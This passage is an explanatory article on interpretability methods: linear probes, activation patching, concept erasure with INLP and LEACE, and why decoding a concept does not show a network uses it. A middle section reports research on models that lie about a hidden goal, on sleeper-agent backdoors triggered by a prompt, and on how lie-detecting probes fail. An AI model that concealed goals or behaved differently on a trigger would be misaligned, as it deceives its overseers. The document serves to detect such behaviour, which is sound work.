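# Causal abstraction and activation patching as alternatives to linear probes for finding which concepts a neural network uses

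## Internal states, concepts and linear probes

Activation patching and causal abstraction are methods for finding which concepts a neural network uses to produce its output. A concept here is a property of the input or task that the network might represent, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a statement is true. Both methods come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and both involve changing a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and recording how the output changes. A linear probe, an older tool that takes less compute, is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the activations without changing them.

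Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, so nobody writes these concepts in by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways of studying the trained network. Reverse engineering means splitting the network into components and then trying to work out what each one does. Concept-based interpretability means starting with a concept the network might use and looking for the components that correspond to it. Activation patching is used in both approaches, while probes belong to the concept-based one.

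### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. At every position the model holds a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study, the vector has 768 entries. It starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position, and then passes through 12 layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream.

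A layer makes its additions in two steps. First come the attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which carry information from one position to another. For the current position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from the streams there, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current stream. Then comes the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time: it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as

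h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

so the stream after any layer equals the embedding plus everything that the heads and MLP blocks have added up to that point.

Transformers are convenient to experiment on because their components add their outputs to a shared residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the attention heads in a layer operate independently and that their outputs add up, so an experimenter can alter one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer. Whatever a component adds to the stream remains available to every later layer unless a later component cancels it.

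After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

A state, or activation, is the vector that the network computes at one place for one input. The place might be the residual stream after layer 8 at the fifth token, or the output of one attention head at that token.

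A common task in this work is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave a drink to" with the other name, Anna. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

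### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers, which take a reading at many places without disturbing what they measure. For a concept with two values the probe is the rule

predicted concept = sign of (w · h + b)

where h is the state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A concept with more than two values gets one such score per value, and the highest score wins. For a quantity, such as the latitude of a city that the text mentions, the score itself is the prediction.

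The Bau Lab course tutorial *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* describes how to train a probe. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs and saves the states at the chosen place. The researcher then adjusts the probe's parameters, w and b, to fit its predictions to the labels as closely as possible, while keeping the network's own weights frozen. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on inputs not used for training. Alain and Bengio point out that training is a convex problem with the usual loss function, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

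Suppose a state has three entries and a probe for grammatical number has learned w = (1.5, 0.5, −0.2) and b = 0.1, where a positive score means plural.

| Phrase | State h | w · h + b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| the keys | (1.1, 0.9, 2.0) | 1.65 + 0.45 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 1.8 | plural |
| the key | (−0.8, −1.0, 1.5) | −1.20 − 0.50 − 0.30 + 0.10 = −1.9 | singular |
| the scissors | (−0.1, 0.4, 1.0) | −0.15 + 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.10 = −0.05 | singular (wrong) |

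If half of 1,000 unseen phrases are plural and the probe classifies 940 of the 1,000 correctly, its accuracy is 94%, compared with 50% for guessing. Grammatical number is then decodable at that place. Papers about detection often report the AUROC, or AUC, instead of accuracy. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

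Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, its labelled data, the network, and the network's training data. A linear probe's score measures how well a linear rule can extract information from a state, not how much information the state contains. A layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the input than that layer did. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, with almost no increases along the way. The information was already in the pixels, and the successive blocks rearranged it into a form that a linear rule can pick up.

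### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why linear probes work despite being so simple. As Barez and colleagues formulate it, a concept corresponds to a direction φ in the space of states. The product φ · h approximately measures how strongly the concept is present in a state h, and adding a multiple of φ to the state changes the network's behaviour accordingly. The standard example comes from word vectors, where the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector. In a looser version of the hypothesis, a concept can correspond to a linear subspace, such as a plane, instead of a single direction.

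The residual stream gives some reason to look for concepts as directions. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, would not change the model's behavior. The 200th entry of a state therefore has no special standing, and a concept may well lie along some combination of all 768 entries. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a network stores concepts linearly from the claim that a linear rule can recover them. Linear probes depend on the second claim. The paper proves that even when both are true, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

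The linear representation hypothesis does not hold for every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and the larger Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. A circle fits in a plane, so this case is consistent with the version of the hypothesis that lets a concept occupy a subspace, though no single direction puts the days in order. Almost nothing could refute the weaker claim that some concepts are linear, because its defenders can always say that the claim doesn't cover a given counterexample.

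Lee and colleagues want every claim about how a network encodes a concept to specify the model, the place in it, the concept and the set of inputs. Their best example is a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes were right only 62–75% of the time when the discs on the board were labelled black and white, but reached 99% at the fourth layer when they were labelled "mine" and "yours". The first result alone looks like evidence against a linear code, although the network's states were the same in both experiments and only the definition of the concept changed.

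Linear probes assume that a network represents concepts linearly, and so do several of the methods meant to improve on them. Erasing a concept by deleting its direction assumes that the concept has a direction. Distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the internal state to find where a concept is represented, assumes that the concept occupies a linear subspace. According to the survey, a substantial fraction of the papers that invoke the linear representation hypothesis use it to justify a method without testing it.

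### Observing a state and setting it

A probe finds a correlation between states and labels across many inputs. In an intervention, by contrast, the researcher sets a state to a chosen value partway through a run, then lets the network recompute everything that comes after, with its weights unchanged. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector v to the stream at one layer also changes what the later heads and MLP blocks add, because they respond non-linearly to their changed input. So although the stream is a sum, the change at later layers is not just v. The only general way to learn the effect is to run the rest of the network.

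The three-entry state shows how far the two kinds of evidence can differ. Suppose that the later layers use only the second entry, and compute the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as 4 times its value. For "the keys" the difference is 3.6, so the network gives "are" the higher probability. The first and second entries are correlated in ordinary text, so the probe has put weight on both.

Changing the first entry from 1.1 to −1.1 lowers the probe's score from 1.8 to −1.5, which flips its prediction to singular, but the logit difference stays at 3.6. If the first entry is restored and the second is changed from 0.9 to −0.9, the probe still predicts plural, with a score of 0.9, but the logit difference falls to −3.6, so the network now gives "is" the higher logit. Collecting more ordinary sentences would have done little to reveal this, because the two entries rarely have opposite signs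 in such sentences.

### Reading a concept and using it

Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation, the step from input to state, from using it, the step from state to output. Probes provide evidence about only the first step. The second step has a stricter standard, under which a network uses a concept at a given place if changing the concept's encoding there changes the output as the concept's role predicts. In the toy example, the output would change from "are" to "is".

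The distinction matters for detecting a deceptive model from its internal states, which there are good reasons to examine. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One was lying, because it had been trained to have the goal, and the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same form. A probe on the internal states, which was a small transformer rather than a linear probe, told them apart with an AUC of 99.5%. At a threshold fixed on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

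If a linear probe is only meant to raise an alarm, it may not matter whether the direction it detects affects the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues take roughly this view of sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. Linear probes identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%, although the examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

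A linear probe for lying can mislead when lying was correlated with other properties in the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing linear probes for truth, lies or deception on cases where truth conflicts with properties that usually accompany it. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The candidate answers are "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but obeys it. Two other tests set truth against the likelihood of the answer and against the beliefs of a character the model is playing. All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests, and many turned out to be tracking obedience or likelihood.

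Deception in a probe's training data may also come with an instruction to lie, and the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely detected deception that arose without an instruction. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones still did so when the response made no claim and therefore contained no lie.

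Safety teams presumably most want to catch spontaneous lies, but no one can assemble a full set of labelled examples of them in advance. A probe's accuracy on the lies already collected doesn't show whether it has found something that shapes the model's answer or something that merely tends to accompany lying. Finding out requires changing the model's internal state and seeing whether the answer changes too, then deciding what kind of change would justify saying that the network uses the concept.

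## Why decoding a concept does not show that the network uses it

Many researchers have taken a high probe score as evidence of how a network does its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, describe a growing body of work that used probes to pinpoint the information models rely on. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. A probe's accuracy measures how closely the network's states are associated with the labels.
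2. A state can carry information that no later part of the network reads.
3. To claim that a network uses a concept is to claim that its output would change, in a particular way, if the concept's encoding changed.

Probe accuracy alone therefore does not show that a network uses a concept. The premise about accuracy only describes how probing works, and the premise about use is partly a choice of words. Someone could say that a network "uses" every concept its states contain, but that would not help explain why the network gave one output and not another. The claim that a state can carry information that no later computation depends on does need a proof, and a network with two inputs is enough to provide one.

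### A network that ignores part of its own state

The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It copies them into a state and computes its output from the state:

h = (x₁, x₂)

output = 1 · h₁ + 0 · h₂

A probe for x₂ with w = (0, 1) and b = −0.5 scores +0.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0, so its accuracy is 100%. But h₂ has an outgoing weight of zero, so setting it to 0, 1 or 500 does not change the network's output.

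Raising that outgoing weight from 0 to 1 leaves the states unchanged, so the probe and its accuracy stay the same, but changing h₂ from 0 to 1 now raises the output by 1. A better probe would not help, because any score computed only from these states and labels must be the same for the network that uses x₂ at this place and the one that doesn't.

A probe on the output would distinguish the two networks, because the first network's output contains no information about x₂. This test is much less useful in a transformer, where a concept can stay in the residual stream, and so remain decodable, through the last layer without affecting the answer.

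It might seem that nobody would have suspected the first network of using x₂, which has nothing to do with its output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a network where the suspicion is natural. It takes three digits, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. A person might add i and j first and then add k, so a researcher could reasonably look for the partial sum i + j inside the network. The network has three hidden units:

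| Hidden unit | Value | Value for the input (1, 2, 3) | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + j | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | i + j + k | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | k | 3 | 0 |

Probes on units 1 and 3 recover i + j and k perfectly, as the two-step hypothesis predicts. But suppose the researcher replaces the 3 in unit 1 with 9, the value that unit would have for the input (4, 5, 6). If the network added k to the partial sum, the output would now be 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6 because the network adds all three digits in one step and doesn't use the partial sum.

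In networks this small, a researcher can see the zeros by reading the weights. Trained transformers rarely have weights of exactly zero, so the researcher has to intervene instead.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Apart from the question of use, we may learn little about the network from a probe's high score, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a state preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any labelling of the input. The paper proposes measuring how much a probe can learn in this way.

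Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, on the states of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built on recurrent networks. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, regardless of the sentence. "Table" might always count as an adverb, for instance, and "quickly" as a plural noun. Grammar is no help with such labels. The probe has to identify the word from its state and memorise the tag that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang then defined

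selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags, but it does almost as well on random ones, so its extra accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes anything more. Cutting it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way of constraining probes, but it did not reliably help. Linear probes were the most selective, though they still memorised a good deal, scoring 71.2% on random tags.

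Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. They therefore reject Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers and liken probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

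However, selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe reads. Both accuracies in the formula come from probing the states, so the two-input networks with outgoing weights of 0 and 1 have the same selectivity for x₂. When Geiger and colleagues probed a language-inference model, switching from accuracy to selectivity did not qualitatively change where the concept seemed to be.

### How expressive a probe should be

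Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. A more general reason to prefer them is that a complex probe can compute a concept that the network itself does not. Suppose a state has one entry for the number of the subject and another for the number of the verb, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the concept is whether the two agree. No linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly. An MLP probe can, but it does so by comparing the entries itself, so its perfect score would not show that the network ever compares them.

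But a later MLP block of the network could make the same comparison, and a researcher who used only linear probes would then miss something the network acts on. Hewitt and Liang met a version of this problem in a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. Even after they tuned the probes for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers scored 92.8%, against 91.0% for the closest equivalent of a linear probe, so a linear rule may be unable to extract some information about syntax.

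Other researchers agreed that probes need controls but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible way to solve the task is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. This number is higher when the probe is harder to learn or takes more bits to describe, so memorising the labels raises it. On Hewitt and Liang's tasks, the paper found that this measure didn't need the careful probe tuning that selectivity did.

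*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task with random tags comes from the probe rather than the network's states. Its method gets the labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. It reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by selectivity, the gap between these two accuracies, it would be the worst method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had ranked it best. If random tags ensured that the states contributed nothing, as intended, the probe should learn the control task equally well from any states. I think the objection is fair, since states that make words easy to identify also make it easy to memorise a tag for each word.

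This dispute is about how much of a score is due to the probe and how much to the state. Settling it would not show whether the network uses the concept.

### Probes that read a correlate

Even a simple, selective probe can track a correlate of the concept rather than the concept itself, like the lie detectors that tracked obedience or likelihood. If researchers can name the correlate, they can test for it with a control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control task to test for position. Its probes take hidden states from a model's written reasoning and predict which ones will lead the model to the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

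The paper uses two controls. One gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so position remains as informative as before but nothing else does. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore doesn't fully explain their success. Some other correlate still might, because researchers can only control for correlates they have thought of.

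### Properties the task does not need

The two-input network is artificial, so Ravichander and colleagues tested in 2020 whether real networks also retain information that is useless for their task after training. They used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They trained one set of sentence encoders on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of mixed tenses, and then trained probes to identify the tense of new sentences.

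For an encoder that averages the states of a recurrent network, the probe predicted tense with 82.9% accuracy when the encoder was trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when it was trained on the past tense alone. Guessing gives 50%. Results were similar for subject number and object number. The probes were small MLPs, but they could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in their training sets.

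Much of the information came from the encoders' initial word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the encoders started with random embeddings instead, using the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and in further synthetic experiments the encoders retained properties that occurred in the data only as random noise.

The experiment shows that a network can encode a property it did not need in training. It does not quite show that the network ignored the property, because Ravichander and colleagues never changed the encoding to see whether the answers changed. They also tested no transformers. A large language model learns from all kinds of text, so it probably uses tense in some cases, but it is harder to tell whether it uses tense for a given output.

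### Two cases from 2026

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) reported a probe that was often right when the model was wrong. Their prompts assign one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with a long stretch of filler after each, and then ask for the value of KEY1. The answer comes from a list of about 50 words, so guessing succeeds about 2% of the time. With 256 tokens of filler, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of the prompts correctly. On trials where it chose a wrong word from the list, a linear probe on its final-layer state picked the right word 73.9% of the time. The researchers trained the probe on half of the trials and tested it on the other half.

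The probe was less accurate in harder conditions. With 512 tokens of filler, the model never answered correctly and the probe's accuracy was 0.390. In a second task, the prompt reassigns a single key several times and asks for its first value. The probe's accuracy on this task was 0.354 at the shorter distance and 0.124 at the longer one.

The final layer makes this an unusually clear case. Apart from normalisation, the model's own last step is also a linear rule applied to that state, so a different set of weights on the same numbers would have given the right answer on most of these trials. Karim and colleagues describe the answer as present but not used. They compare the information that the state carries about the right answer, I(V; H), with the information that the model's choice carries about it, I(V; Y), and call the ratio routing efficiency:

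η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

A ratio far below 1 means that most of the available information never reaches the output. But "not used" may be too strong for any single trial, because the encoding of the right word could have raised that word's logit without raising it above the competing word's. Distinguishing this case from one where the encoding has no influence requires changing the encoding and measuring the logits. The prompts are also synthetic, and the paper leaves open whether the same thing happens when models answer questions about real documents.

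The November 2026 case concerns where in a network a concept matters. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text. They gave Chameleon-7B two kinds of text-only problem: following directions on a grid and evaluating logical expressions. A linear probe on the full state distinguished the two kinds with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers.

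The researchers then removed a direction that separates the model's representations of text from those of images. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points but did not lower accuracy on the logic problems. The drop was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and at most 6 points at any layer before layer 5. Removing the direction at layer 20 had no effect. These differences could not be predicted from the probe's scores, which were perfect.

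The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes because the probe and the intervention targeted different things. Zhang and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to vocabulary, because one kind of problem contains words like "left" and "forward" and the other contains "True" and "and". So the probe detected a correlate of spatial reasoning, and its score is weak evidence of whether the model ignored a spatial concept in the other layers.

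Their results for another model, BAGEL, are a closer match because the probe and the intervention used the same direction. In the part of BAGEL that handles image understanding, a probe restricted to that direction reached an accuracy of 0.729, well above random directions. Yet removing the direction hurt performance on spatial problems no more than on logical ones. The direction may still have contributed to the model's performance in some more general way.

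In a third model, Emu3, a probe identified whether a navigation route ended ahead of or behind its starting point with 90.4% accuracy, while the model answered only 12–18% of the same problems correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but fails to access it or turn it into an answer. However, the probe was most accurate at the earliest layer, so it may have inferred the end point from traces of the words in the directions, before the network had computed it.

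### What probes are good for

These objections apply only to probes used as evidence that a network uses a concept. The sleeper-agent monitors, for example, can rely on a correlate of what they are meant to detect, as long as the correlation holds. Interventions are also unnecessary for finding out what an observer could learn from a network's states, such as private information about a user.

Probes also take little compute. Karim and colleagues trained each probe with 100 gradient steps on saved states. Zhang and colleagues used about 50 GPU-hours just to compare their intervention in Chameleon-7B with removing 60 random directions.

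A low probe score can also be informative. At the middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B, Karim and colleagues' probe found the right word on only 8.3% of the error trials at the shorter distance, and on 73.9% at the final layer. If a carefully trained linear probe does no better than chance on plenty of data, the concept is not linearly decodable at that place for those inputs, and a method that looks for a single direction there will find little. The network might still encode the concept non-linearly, or at another token position. We could conclude that the network cannot be using the concept at that place only if no function of the state there could predict it.

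Zhang and colleagues recommend running a probe along the candidate direction at every layer, then intervening first at the layers where the probe is informative. This saves computation, but relying on probe accuracy can miss directions that the network uses. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction whose removal did the most selective damage to spatial reasoning distinguished navigation problems from logical ones with an accuracy of only 0.540, while random directions averaged 0.825. A researcher who ranked directions by how well they separated the two tasks would have discarded it.

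## Removing a decoded concept from the states

If a network uses a concept to produce its output, deleting the concept from its states should make the output worse. This is the simplest way to turn a linear probe into a test of whether the network uses the concept, because the probe provides the direction to delete.

Removing the direction w from a state h means subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

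h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

After the removal, w · h′ is zero for every input, so the probe gives every input the same score. The components of the state orthogonal to w don't change.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Projecting out a probe's weight vector w disables that probe, but a new probe trained on the edited states may find the concept along another direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore alternate between training a linear probe and projecting out its w until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They call the method iterative nullspace projection (INLP) because each step projects the states onto the nullspace of w, the set of states for which w · h = 0.

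Take four states with two entries each. Suppose the probe is a support vector machine, whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the classes.

| Phrase | Original state | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| plural B | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| singular A | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| singular B | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |

In round 1 the probe learns w = (1, 0) and classifies all four phrases correctly. Projecting out w sets the first entry to zero. A new probe with w = (0, 1) can still get three of the four right, because plural B and singular B differ in the second entry. Round 2 removes that direction as well, which erases grammatical number along with everything else in the state.

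A real state has hundreds of entries, so each round removes a smaller share of it. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors to remove the difference between male-associated and female-associated words. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small MLP could still tell the two groups apart with 85.0% accuracy. INLP removes only the information that linear probes can find, and an MLP block later in a network might be able to recover the rest.

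### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical properties affect the predictions of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They deleted one property at a time from BERT's last-layer states, passed the edited states to the part of the model that predicts words, and counted how often it still gave the right word. In their main experiment the word was visible in the input, so BERT gave the right word about 94% of the time before any deletion.

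Deleting directions can hurt the network's performance whatever they encode, so the researchers also deleted an equal number of random directions. If this hurt performance as much as deleting the property's directions, they concluded that there was no evidence that the network used the property.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
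|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a decodable but apparently unused concept. The probe found them far more often than guessing would, yet removing information about them from the states slightly improved BERT's word accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one.

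The paper's best-known finding is that the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero (p = 0.87). This result depends on how one measures the probe's success. If the six properties are ranked by how much more accurate the probe was than always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the drop in word accuracy is about 0.77. Six data points are weak evidence for either correlation, and INLP deletes more directions for properties with more labels, which inflates their apparent importance. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance for a similar reason.

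They also looked at which predicted words changed, which is better evidence of use than a fall in accuracy alone. For this, they hid the word from BERT so that it had to rely on context. Deleting part of speech cut accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say". We would expect a model that had been using part of speech and lost it to confuse parts of speech in this way.

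In the hidden-word experiments, deleting the 12 part-of-speech tags did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes read the tags accurately only towards the last layers. A researcher looking for the highest probe score would have missed layer 3.

### Deleting fewer directions

BERT's states have 768 entries, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little for the model to use. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared INLP with two methods that delete only one direction per label. Each cell gives word accuracy after deleting the property, then after deleting the same number of random directions.

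| Property | INLP (%) | Mean Projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than deleting the property in two of the three cases, so those two results are not evidence that the model uses the property. The other methods passed this control in every case. BERT still seems to depend on grammatical role, but deleting it lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points rather than the 87 that Elazar and colleagues measured.

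Mean Projection deletes the direction that runs from one class's average state to the average of the others. In the four-state example, the plural average is (1, 1) and the singular average is (−1, −1), so the direction to delete is (1, 1). The plural and singular states then become the same two points, (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so no probe can tell the classes apart. The states still have one dimension left. In experiments on gender, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

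*LEACE* (2023) proved why the averages matter: no linear probe can improve on a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all the classes have the same average state. One half of the proof is short. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have if every state were replaced by the class average. If the class averages are equal, the probe gives them all the same score, and it might as well ignore the state. (A linear score might still rank one class above the other more often than chance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, so an AUROC could remain above 0.5.)

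LEACE finds the linear edit that makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change to the states. It rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out whatever is correlated with the label, and reverses the rescaling. In the example, it turns each state (a, b) into (0, b − a). The average squared change is 2, compared with 2.5 for Mean Projection and 3 for the two rounds of INLP.

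### Damage to other information

A more serious problem is that the probe may have learned a direction that is only partly about the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept has its own entries in the state and a probe could reach perfect accuracy using only those entries. Suppose another feature is correlated with the concept among the examples closest to the probe's boundary. Giving that feature a little weight moves those examples further from the boundary. A probe trained to maximise the distance between the boundary and the closest examples will therefore use the feature, even though this cannot improve its accuracy.

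Consider a classifier that predicts whether someone is a doctor. The first entry of the state encodes profession and the second encodes gender. The classifier answers "doctor" when the first entry is positive and ignores the second. In the training data gender and profession are correlated, so the gender probe learns the slanted direction w = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it out has this effect on two doctors:

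| Gender entry | Original state | w · h | Edited state | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.5, 2) | 1.9 | (−0.64, 0.48) | not a doctor (wrong) |
| −2 | (0.5, −2) | −1.3 | (1.28, −0.96) | doctor |

The classifier ignored gender before "gender" was deleted, but its answer depends on gender afterward. Because accuracy fell after the deletion, amnesic probing would wrongly count gender as a concept the classifier had used.

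Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained networks. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so that the classifiers would not use it, and then applied INLP. In one test, the classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Accuracy fell to chance whenever contradictions and negation words were correlated in the data used for the removal. Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In a test on synthetic text, the concept was sentence length, which the classifier had not relied on before the removal. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25% in one condition.

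Random directions are a weak control for this kind of damage because they don't tend to line up with the correlated feature. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to BERT and retrained its final step. If accuracy returned, losing the labels could account for the damage. For grammatical role, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed something else as well. But a full recovery is ambiguous when the concept is correlated with the task, since the labels may help the model compensate for other lost information.

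Deleting fewer directions does not solve the problem either. If men in the data are doctors more often than women are, the average profession entry differs between the two groups, and LEACE has to remove that difference too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that still makes the class averages equal but preserves the covariance between the states and the task label, so the researcher needs to know in advance what to preserve.

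### Complete and selective interventions

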